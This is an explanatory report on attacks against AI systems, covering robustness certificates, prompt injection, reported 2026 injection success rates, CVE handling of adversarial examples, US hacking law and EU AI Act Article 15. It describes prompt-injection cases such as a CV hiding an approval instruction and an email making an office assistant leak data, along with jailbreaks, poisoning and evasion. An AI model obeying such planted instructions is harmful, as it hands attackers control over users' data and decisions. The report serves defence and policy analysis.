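Certificates also cover only particular kinds of change. The usual ones don't cover rotating or shifting a picture, and they don't protect against poisoning or the theft of a model. They can even help an attacker, because they reveal where adversarial examples cannot be and so narrow the search. Cullen and colleagues therefore want developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that certification could make a company that uses these systems less secure, because a company that believes it has a guarantee may see no need for other protection.

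The mathematics is still correct. If attackers can't alter inputs by more than the certified distance, the model's answers will stay the same under attack. But few operators can know that attackers will stay within that limit, since nothing forces them to. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only dependable signal at present is the system's failure to certify an input, which is a reason to suspect that input. That is useful, but much less than a buyer would probably expect from a product with "certified robustness".

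### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the database fix

Prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to keep the alteration small, so a distance such as ε is of little use in describing the attack. Security engineers have often compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's cybersecurity advisory body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that this comparison is dangerous.

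SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, someone types a command into a website's form, for instance in the box for a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the user's text separately, so that it treats whatever the user types as data, not as a command.

Prompt injection looks similar at first. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that instructs a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. But a language model has no separate place for commands. It calculates

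p(next token | all the text so far),

where a token is a word or part of a word. The recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV enter this calculation as one sequence, and the model has no built-in boundary between them. Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of the text, or mark which parts are data, and these measures do make attacks harder. In David C's view they only lay a distinction over a technology that doesn't have one, so prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has.

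This argument is about how current language models work, so it doesn't prove that nobody could build a model with a firm boundary. But the record of defences so far supports the argument. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that 12 published defences failed under adaptive testing, most of them in over 90% of attempts.

David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker doesn't have. Designers can normally correct a confused deputy, but David C considers language models inherently confusable and therefore advises developers to limit what the system can do. They should assume that an attacker will gain control of every tool the model can use, and should restrict those tools with ordinary program code, which works the same way whatever the model has read.

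A simple version of this advice is that a model should have no more power than the person whose text it is reading. An email assistant that opens a message from a stranger could still summarize it, but the surrounding software would block the assistant from forwarding other messages while the stranger's text was involved. An attacker might still fool the model but would achieve much less.

Such limits make the product less useful. A customer who wants an assistant to pay invoices that arrive by email is asking it to act on text from strangers, which the rule forbids. David C accepts that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

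The other recommendations are more familiar. Developers should log what the model reads and does, since failed attempts to use a tool may show that someone is refining an attack. They should not rely on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword a command. Buyers should be wary of any product whose maker claims it stops prompt injection altogether.

### Injection rates in 2026

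Some developers now publish how often prompt injection succeeds in their tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test has 37 scenarios in which a model works as an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks with software tools. The 1,804 attacks came from public competitions and aimed at serious harm, such as leaking private data or making unintended payments. The figures show how likely an attacker was to succeed within a given number of attempts:

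| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The risk after 15 attempts was less than a sixth of Fable 5's. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that the competitors had targeted directly, because attacks made for a particular model would have put that model at a disadvantage.

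The Claude models ran with some of the filters that Anthropic uses in its products, but without its specific protections against prompt injection. When a filter blocked a request, an older model answered instead, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. The substitution seems to have made little difference. Attackers succeeded in one of 1,653 runs with the older model and in four of 5,471 with Fable 5.1.

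The attack success rate depended heavily on the kind of task. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, but 0.3% when it wrote code. The gap was much larger in February 2026, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, attacks in one coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. In a screen-based system, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards switched on. The February and September tests differed, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but they do show that a single injection rate means little unless the developer also reports the task and the number of attempts.

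OpenAI has also reported progress. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material such as emails and web pages, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model 3.77% of the time. Attacks typed directly by a user succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October results for the newer GPT-6 Sol, against which indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time and direct ones 0.01%. If the tests were comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in two months. Both companies released newer models in November.

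These percentages don't measure how likely a customer is to suffer a breach. Anthropic points out that testers in its more demanding evaluations can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks discovery with every attempt. But attackers can work on a large scale. If a message with a success rate of 0.1% reached 100,000 inboxes with AI assistants, it would hijack about 100 assistants on average. The actual number could be much higher or lower, because a message that fools one copy of a model will often fool the others.

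Fixed collections of attacks have the same flaw as a fixed pass mark for images. Anthropic warns that a model may do well against known attacks and remain open to new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models were scoring so well on common robustness tests that the tests had lost much of their value. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to look for new weaknesses. Anthropic uses an outside tool that adjusts its attacks to what the model does.

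The number of successful attacks a test finds can also be misleading. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden with two automated attack tools. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks on a small language model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 difficult tasks, using attacks that neither copy had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The sample is small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested.

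They attribute this to the tools rewording the same few successful tricks. A supplier that advertises testing against thousands of attacks may therefore have covered only a handful of techniques, and a buyer or regulator would need to ask how many of the attacks were really different. The researchers also built a training system that rewards finding new techniques and teaches the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average in a standard test. Attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

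## How weaknesses in models are found, reported and recorded

Software companies and security researchers have a settled routine for handling flaws in ordinary software. Someone reports the flaw, the company fixes it, and users learn from a public record that they should install the fix. Almost every step of this routine works poorly for adversarial examples, because it is often unclear who should receive the report and there is rarely a fix to install. Companies have recorded some attacks on AI products, including prompt injections, but they often treat weaknesses in the models themselves as outside this routine. Anti-hacking law also fits these attacks poorly, and it creates risks for people who look for weaknesses in order to report them.

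### The routine for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher finds that a PDF reader crashes when a document has a very long title, and that an attacker can use the crash to take over the computer. She tells the software's maker privately and delays publishing so that the company can prepare an update. Programmes for receiving such reports were controversial at first, but Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as widespread among companies and compulsory for US federal agencies.

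The flaw also gets an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. The product's maker often issues the identifier. If the maker refuses to issue one for a flaw that is already public, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a supervising organisation to decide whether the flaw qualifies. The system had about 1,500 identifiers in 1999, its first year. It added 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

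Analysts then rate the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They may also assign it to a category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the types of mistake that lead to such flaws. The crash in one version of one PDF reader, for example, has its own CVE identifier and is a case of "buffer overflow", a weakness in which too much input overwrites memory. Once the company has published its update, scanning software on customers' networks can check which version of the reader is installed and warn the customers if it is out of date.

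A CVE identifier can have legal consequences. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explain that when US government rules require federal agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database. NIST runs this database and accepts only flaws that have a CVE identifier. Agencies may therefore not have to patch a weakness without one, even if many research papers describe it. The CVE system is voluntary, although product security law can separately require manufacturers to report flaws to the authorities.

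### Where adversarial examples do not fit

Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if weaknesses in machine learning went through this routine. One of their examples was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two popular programs that detect people in pictures.

Weaknesses in models are relatively easy to find, and researchers published more than 1,900 papers on attacks of this kind between 2014 and 2020. Locating the flaw is harder. An analyst can trace the PDF reader's crash to a faulty line of code, but Musser and colleagues point out that weaknesses in models come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training method. Developers can hardly predict these weaknesses before training, and afterwards there are too many possible inputs to test. Both person detectors had learned from the same public collection of photographs, so the flaw might be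 in the photographs, the training method or the finished models.

The researcher then has to find someone to tell, which is hard because anyone can download the two detectors and build them into a product, and companies rarely disclose which models they use. Researchers in this field also tend to publish without warning anyone first. Spring and colleagues expected this habit to clash with the security profession's practice of giving companies time to prepare. But the profession gives companies that time on the assumption that a fix is coming. If nobody knows how to repair a weakness, there is no obvious date to end secrecy, and publication may help attackers more than users. The workshop that Musser and colleagues describe did not settle the matter, though many participants wanted developers of high-risk systems to disclose important trade-offs, such as between security and performance, but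 opposed publishing every vulnerability.

Issuing identifiers requires deciding how many separate flaws there are. The CVE system generally gives separate identifiers to flaws that a developer can fix separately. If the flaw lies in the training method, a single identifier would cover almost every neural network, and the owner of a particular product would learn very little from it. If it lies in the finished model, each model would need its own identifier, and practically every new model would have an open entry from the day of its release.

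Models also change more often than the records are designed for. A typical CVE record lists a version, such as 3.2.9, and all earlier versions as vulnerable. Musser and colleagues note that some organisations retrain their models continuously, while others adapt a central model separately on many devices. An attack or a countermeasure may work on only some of the resulting versions. A record could therefore be out of date within days, or be accurate for only some customers' devices.

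The rules also require deciding whether the T-shirt reveals a vulnerability. A vulnerability must violate a security policy, but every detector misses some people even when nobody is attacking it. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. If a manufacturer promised that its detector would miss no more than one person in a thousand, a shirt that reliably hid its wearer would cause the detector to exceed that limit. But few products come with such a figure, and security analysts are not used to policies that allow a certain number of failures.

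### A severity score of 10

CVSS asks analysts to assume a reasonable worst case. For the PDF reader, they can work out what an attacker could do with the computer. A weakness that affects neural networks in general could appear in a photo album or in a car, so the worst case is very bad. Spring and colleagues scored the general weakness as follows:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | Some systems accept inputs remotely |
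| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | Attackers can automate it |
| What access rights are needed? | None | Some systems accept inputs without a login |
| Must a user do anything? | No | The model processes the input by itself |
| Can the effects spread? | Yes | A fooled model can change what a car or robot does |
| Loss of confidentiality? | None | Left out of the calculation |
| Loss of integrity? | High | The attacker controls the model's answer |
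| Loss of availability? | High | A car could crash |

The result is 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable and suspected that the scoring system was at fault. If most models scored above 9, the scores would no longer help anyone decide what to deal with first.

The last step is to patch the flaw, which for a model may be expensive or, as Musser and colleagues warned, impossible. If no patch is possible, organisations whose internal rules set deadlines for fixing every flaw with a CVE identifier would have to switch the system off, change the rule or remain in breach of it. They could still reduce the danger from the T-shirt without changing the model, for instance by requiring staff to wear a uniform or by installing infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern.

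Despite these problems, participants in the 2022 workshop didn't want a separate process for AI. They thought the existing tools were broad enough for many weaknesses in models, provided security staff worked with people who understood machine learning. Without that help, attacks can go unnoticed, since recognizing one may take expertise that a normal security team doesn't have. The participants also lacked a trusted forum where companies could tell one another about attacks they had seen.

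### The 2020 warning about gradient descent

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a note on neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's settings in small steps to reduce its errors. The note warned that an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always fool it, and that known cases had taken from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. One of its examples was a demonstration on a closed course in which stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes.

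CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training and general protective measures around the model. It had notified no companies, because the warning did not concern any particular product. It left the note's severity fields blank, and the note had an internal CERT/CC number but no CVE identifier.

Spring and several of the note's authors later examined whether the note should have had a CVE identifier. The CVE rules of the time suggested that it should. They provided for one shared identifier when nobody can use a method securely, and MD5, an outdated cryptographic algorithm, already had one. But some analysts at CERT/CC thought that the problem was a general type of weakness and belonged in the CWE. They were concerned that nobody owns gradient descent, that attackers cannot reach every model trained with it, and that an identifier would trigger deadlines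 nobody could meet. Spring's group made no recommendation.

In January 2021, The Next Web's *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* reported that a search of the National Vulnerability Database found no entries on adversarial attacks or adversarial examples among more than 145,000 records. Searches of GitHub's database of security advisories and of reports on HackerOne, a platform that pays people for finding flaws, also found nothing. Researchers had submitted about 1,100 papers on the subject to a single paper archive in 2020.

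A keyword search is a crude test. Spring and colleagues mention a 2019 CVE for a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no details, but the flaw may well have been an adversarial weakness described in other terms. Even so, the gap between the number of papers and the number of records is striking.

### What the records contain now

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list maintained by the non-profit MITRE, has had a category for adversarial inputs since March 2018. The category, *CWE-1039*, covers products that use machine learning to recognize something but do not properly handle inputs altered to mislead them. MITRE updated the description in 2025, and its examples now include altered road signs and prompts that get a chatbot to bypass its safety rules. MITRE calls these prompts "prompt injection", although many specialists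 keep that term for attacks hidden in material that the model reads.

Companies seldom use the category. A separate index page, also titled *CWE-1039*, listed only three CVEs in the category in mid-2026. One was a flaw in the product Aidex that let a logged-in user manipulate its chatbot into revealing other users' credentials. Another was a fault in how Cisco security products inspected file transfers, and its description does not mention machine learning.

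The third is the clearest case of an adversarial example with a CVE. It affects Windows Hello, which lets people log in to a computer with their face. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-26644*, Microsoft attributes the flaw to inadequate handling of adversarial inputs, which allowed an attacker at the computer to pass as someone else. *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.1 and lists the affected Windows versions.

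The routine worked here because Microsoft was responsible for the product and could update it, and because a login screen is clearly supposed to keep strangers out. Scoring a specific product was also much more useful than giving neural networks in general a 10.0. But the update only dealt with the attack that researchers had reported, and doesn't show that the face recognition has no other adversarial examples.

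Prompt injection got its own category in 2024. An employee of the security company Praetorian proposed it that June, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the list kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre. The category covers products that build prompts for a language model from outside text without adequately separating that text from the instructions. CIRCL also shows a CVE in this category for GitLab, a service for storing and managing program code, and gives the exact versions that fixed the problem. The best-known prompt injection CVE is probably EchoLeak, which Microsoft published in June 2025. An attacker's email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak the recipient's data without the recipient clicking on anything.

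Fixes of this kind usually change the product around the model, for example by blocking the route by which data leaves. The developer can give the fix a version number and customers can check whether they have it, even though the model may still follow a stranger's instructions. This may explain why prompt injection has been easier to record in the CVE system than altered images.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of cooperating AI programs to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 and find those related to AI. About 1,340 (1.05%) were conventional flaws in software used to build AI products, and about 670 (0.52%) involved attacks on AI itself. Companies began to disclose more of the second kind in 2024. The figures are approximate because AI did the sorting, but 670 is far more than the three listed under CWE-1039, so companies evidently record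 most such flaws under other categories.

Maugeri classified the 670 CVEs using the 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. It separates attacks on predictive models, such as image classifiers, from attacks on generative models, such as chatbots. Within each group, it sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control, and by the stage at which the attack happens. An attacker may want to make the model give wrong answers, stop it working or extract private information. With generative models, an attacker may also want to get round the restrictions on what the model will produce. The taxonomy gives engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't record which products are vulnerable. Maugeri found that some of its categories were underrepresented among the CVEs, and he asked companies to write more detailed reports.

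### Who decides what counts

The CVE rules that took effect on 25 August 2026 apply to AI products. An organisation that issues CVE identifiers may not refuse one solely because a flaw involves AI or machine learning. It should issue one whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards issuing one if the decision is unclear. On these points the rules favour recording weaknesses in models more than the CERT/CC analysts did in 2020.

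Other provisions in the CVE Program's rules, however, narrow what counts as a vulnerability. Getting past a detection method that is "inherently imperfect" should not normally count, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A doctored PDF that evades a malware detector would therefore probably not count. Physical attacks should not count either, unless the product has a security feature, claim or policy against them. A stranger who fools a face login clearly defeats a security feature, but a sticker on a road sign is harder to classify, and the rules' examples give little help because they concern stolen devices and access to computer chips. A CVE identifier would be easier to justify if the carmaker had advertised its sign recognition as tamper-resistant.

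Whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier depends largely on the company responsible for the product, which usually decides first. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and other problems with model behaviour from its CVE policy, and asks people to report them through other channels. It also generally does not issue identifiers for flaws on its own servers. That makes some sense if customers have nothing to install, but a customer might still want to know that an assistant had been open to attack for six months, for instance to check whether any data had leaked.

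NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument against assigning identifiers to models. The chipmaker, which also releases models, compares a model to a database that answers every query it receives. If a website lets strangers send harmful queries to the database, the website is at fault. Similarly, a model that misreads an altered picture is applying what it learned in training, and the surrounding application should have restricted or checked the input. Since any model is open to such attacks, NVIDIA argues, an identifier for one of them would give its users no specific information. NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, for a model in which someone has deliberately planted hidden behaviour through poisoned training data, because an identifier would let users find the tampered file and replace it.

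The argument is convincing for a general warning like the one about gradient descent, but weaker for a specific attack such as the T-shirt, which defeats particular detectors that people can name and download. An operator who learned of the attack could change the cameras or stop using the detector. The comparison with databases also assumes that the application can recognize a harmful input, but methods for detecting adversarial examples have a poor record. Spring and colleagues saw some value even in giving every model an open entry, because it would remind people to think carefully before relying on a model for security.

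NVIDIA's view seems close to that of the people who run the CVE system. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide to when flaws in AI products should receive identifiers. The working group behind it stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* deals instead with the many vulnerabilities that AI companies may discover using their own models.

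### Why an altered road sign is hard to call hacking

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing or damaging a computer without authorization, as well as exceeding authorized access. Victims can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges.

Some attacks on models clearly break existing law. Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider an attacker who intercepts a model while a company is downloading it and alters the file. They regard this as a straightforward violation, much like any other tampering with data in transit.

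Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a car doesn't enter the car's computer. The car's camera picks up the stickers from a public road. Kendra Albert of the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, a co-author of the 2018 paper, told SC Media in *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning’s square peg* that such attacks are more like the card game Go Fish than hacking, because they don't require getting into any part of a computer.

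For online services, Kumar and colleagues suggested that terms of service might fill the gap, because some courts had treated a breach of them as exceeding authorized access. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that people who may use a computer exceed their access when they enter parts of it that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits. Someone who uses stickers to fool a car has usually not agreed to any terms with the carmaker.

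The damage clause is more promising for a prosecutor because it doesn't require the attacker to gain access first. It applies to someone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. Musser and colleagues note that the Act defines damage broadly, to include undermining the integrity of a system, its software or its data, or making any of these less available. Kumar and colleagues explain how the clause might cover the stop sign. On their reading, the car is a computer, the stickers transmit code to it through the camera, and the resulting misreading damages it. They apply similar reasoning to a doctored cheque that makes a bank's software read too large an amount.

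Both parts of the argument can be challenged. People don't normally call putting a sticker on a sign transmitting code, and if that counted, holding up a misleading poster in front of a camera might count too. It is also doubtful that the car's system is impaired, since its software and data are unchanged and it will read the next sign correctly. The bank's loss of money is a harm, but it doesn't by itself impair the integrity of a computer system. SC Media, reporting on a talk by Albert and others, therefore concluded that poisoning is the only attack on machine learning that would cause damage as the Act defines it. A prosecutor could answer that a system whose output an attacker controls has lost its integrity while the attack lasts. That reading fits the definition's wording, but courts have not yet settled the point.

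Poisoning is an easier case because it changes the model itself. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoned medical data changed the recommended dosage for a tenth of patients by 359%. Some poisoning cases are still borderline. If a chatbot learns from everyone who talks to it, it isn't obvious when rude messages become an attack, or when the chatbot counts as damaged.

### Protection for researchers

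A broader reading of the damage clause increases the risk for people who test systems in order to report weaknesses. Researchers face little risk under the Act when they attack their own copy of a model, but more when they test someone else's service, which is often the only way to find out whether an attack works in practice.

A company can reduce this risk by inviting tests, since a researcher who follows the terms of the invitation has authorization. Many companies already invite tests of their ordinary software. Dempsey argued in 2021 that such programmes should be assumed to cover AI as well, but that companies and agencies should say so expressly for now, because many people might not otherwise realize it. An invitation protects only people who stay within the limits the company sets.

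In May 2022 the US Department of Justice instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, meaning tests that aim to find or fix security flaws and that avoid harming the public. The department can withdraw this policy, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing. The policy protects only security research, and it is unclear how far that includes research on jailbreaks or other harmful model behaviour. OpenAI, for example, classes these as safety problems and handles them separately from security vulnerabilities.

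In 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies commit to a safe harbour for outside testers. Companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure, or to close their accounts, since losing an account can end a research project even without a lawsuit. These promises would be quick to introduce and could cover both safety and security. But they would bind only the companies that made them, so researchers would still depend on the goodwill of the company they were testing. A statutory defence would be more dependable because it would apply to every company and in private lawsuits.

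### The case for and against a new offence

The case for a new anti-hacking law is that the present one, the CFAA, is unclear, and a specific offence could make clear to both attackers and researchers which acts are illegal. An attacker who deliberately causes a car to misread a sign might escape liability under the CFAA because of a dispute over the word "transmit", while someone who did less harm by guessing a password would not. Kumar and colleagues thought it far from clear that courts would resolve such questions consistently.

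The offence is hard to define. A law against giving misleading inputs to an AI system could cover people who wear sunglasses to avoid face recognition, or job applicants who choose their words to please a screening program. Kumar and colleagues also mention dissidents who might use specially made glasses to escape identification by an oppressive government. Technically, these are all evasion attacks. They differ from altering a stop sign in their purpose and in the danger to others, which existing offences often address already. A person who tampers with a stop sign can face charges whether or not the victim's car uses AI, and someone who fools a bank's cheque reader commits fraud.

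Musser and colleagues advised against new legislation for these reasons and preferred to see how cases developed in the courts. That still seems the better course. Machine learning systems often keep too few records to show that an attack took place or who was behind it, and creating a new offence would do little about this practical obstacle to prosecution. A new offence could also discourage the researchers whose reports the CVE system depends on. If legislators act, they could limit these risks by requiring intent to cause serious harm and including a defence for good-faith research.

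## What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against attacks, and it explicitly includes adversarial examples. It sets no minimum score, and other articles allow some risk to remain. The requirement will apply to recruitment tools and similar systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028.

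### Who must comply, and from when

The duty falls on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market. An American company that sells a recruitment tool to French employers will therefore have to comply.

A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside body's approval under certain EU safety laws, as many medical devices do.

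Article 15 doesn't directly cover some of the products that researchers have attacked most often. Spam filters face no mandatory requirements under the Act, as Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026). Cars have their own EU safety legislation, so Article 15 doesn't directly cover a car that misreads an altered stop sign. Lawmakers are supposed to add matching requirements to that legislation later. In July 2026 they also removed machinery, which would include a warehouse robot, from Article 15's direct coverage. The Commission must write equivalent rules for AI in machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

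The July amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also postponed Article 15. It had been due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

Systems already on sale don't have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly. A provider that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, for example, can keep selling the same product for years without meeting Article 15. Only tools intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason not to change old designs, because rebuilding a tool to resist a new attack might count as a significant change, and the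 provider would then have to meet all the requirements.

### What Article 15 contains

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out all five paragraphs of the article. Paragraph 1 contains the general rule that a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but it gives no figures.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which has to be covered by the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics". The omission is odd because resistance to attack is probably the hardest of the three to measure.

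Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary inputs could be very misleading on its own, because it doesn't measure resistance to attack. Article 13 reduces this problem by requiring the instructions to also cover the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which in the Act means resilience to unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to these, for instance by having a backup. If a system keeps learning while in use, its provider must also reduce the risk that it learns from its own biased outputs.

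Deliberate attacks come under paragraph 5, which begins with a general duty. Systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For AI-specific vulnerabilities, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of attacks:

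- data poisoning and model poisoning
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- "model flaws".

The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. This is broader than the definition in most research on images, because it doesn't require the change to be small or invisible. A wig or sticker that fools a face recognition system would count. The Act also covers measures to detect and respond to attacks, as well as to prevent them. A provider that can't prevent an attack can still detect it and limit the damage, which is often the most that current methods allow.

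Paragraph 4 covers robustness and applies when nobody intended the failure, while paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and applies when someone did. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to find tumours in X-rays. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the system makes mistakes because the images look slightly different, that is a robustness problem. If someone alters an X-ray file to hide a tumour, that is a cybersecurity problem. The provider may not know at first which has happened, because the system misses a tumour in both cases.

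### How resistance to attack became "cybersecurity"

Machine learning researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", and early EU documents also treated it as part of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck, traces how this classification changed. The 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, written by an expert group the Commission appointed, put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper still listed it under "robustness and accuracy".

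The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it put resistance to attack under cybersecurity. The final Act kept this arrangement, but Recital 27, part of its explanatory introduction, still describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues think this wording is left over from the 2019 guidelines.

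The new arrangement also conflicts with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidents as well as attacks. Article 15 puts accidents under robustness. Yet the AI Act accepts certificates issued under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificates cover them. A certificate might therefore be based on a different meaning of "cybersecurity" from the one in Article 15.

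The choice of category matters because paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 set different levels of protection and call for different kinds of measures. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also count as compliance with Article 15, but only for cybersecurity. The results of adversarial tests belong under the legal heading of cybersecurity, although most researchers would file them under "robustness".

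### Problems with the wording

The two paragraphs seem to require more protection against accidents than against attacks, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have expected more of providers in areas where providers have more control. For example, a provider can find out how well its X-ray system works with a new machine, but it can't control what an attacker will try next.

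This explanation is sensible, but the difference may matter little in practice. Few providers could comply if "as resilient as possible" required every available measure, regardless of cost. Nolte and colleagues say that providers must weigh robustness against the Act's other requirements, and they describe the standard for cybersecurity as only slightly lower. A court would be unlikely to excuse a weak defence against a well-known attack merely because paragraph 5 lacks the words "as possible".

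Another difficulty is that Article 15 regulates systems, while most research measures models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component, including the model, and then combine the results to assess the whole system. They point out that paragraph 5 mentions training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model. On this reading, a provider would have to know how easily its model could be fooled, even if the rest of the system caught most of the errors.

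A system can still be acceptable overall when its model is weak. Suppose altered pictures fool a model in 30% of attempts, and a separate check stops 90% of those. If the check works equally well on all of them, attackers succeed in 3% of attempts. But it often doesn't, because an attacker who knows about the check will choose pictures that defeat both it and the model. The provider would therefore have to attack the system as a whole, in addition to testing the model and the check separately.

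"Model flaws" is the vaguest term in the list. In ordinary software, a flaw usually means a mistake in the code, but the other items in the list are attacks, and most of them work on models that function as their developers intended. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading "model flaws" as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading fits the context but clarifies little, because the Act doesn't define "AI-specific vulnerability" either.

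Under the test they propose, a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with fixed rules written by people. The test works well for an X-ray reader that misses a tumour after invisible changes to the picture, but less well for the PDF malware detector that researchers fooled by adding harmless keywords, since someone could fool a handwritten keyword rule in the same way. One of the earliest demonstrations of an evasion attack might therefore not involve an AI-specific vulnerability. The general duty in paragraph 5 would still cover such a weakness in a high-risk system, because it refers to system vulnerabilities of any kind.

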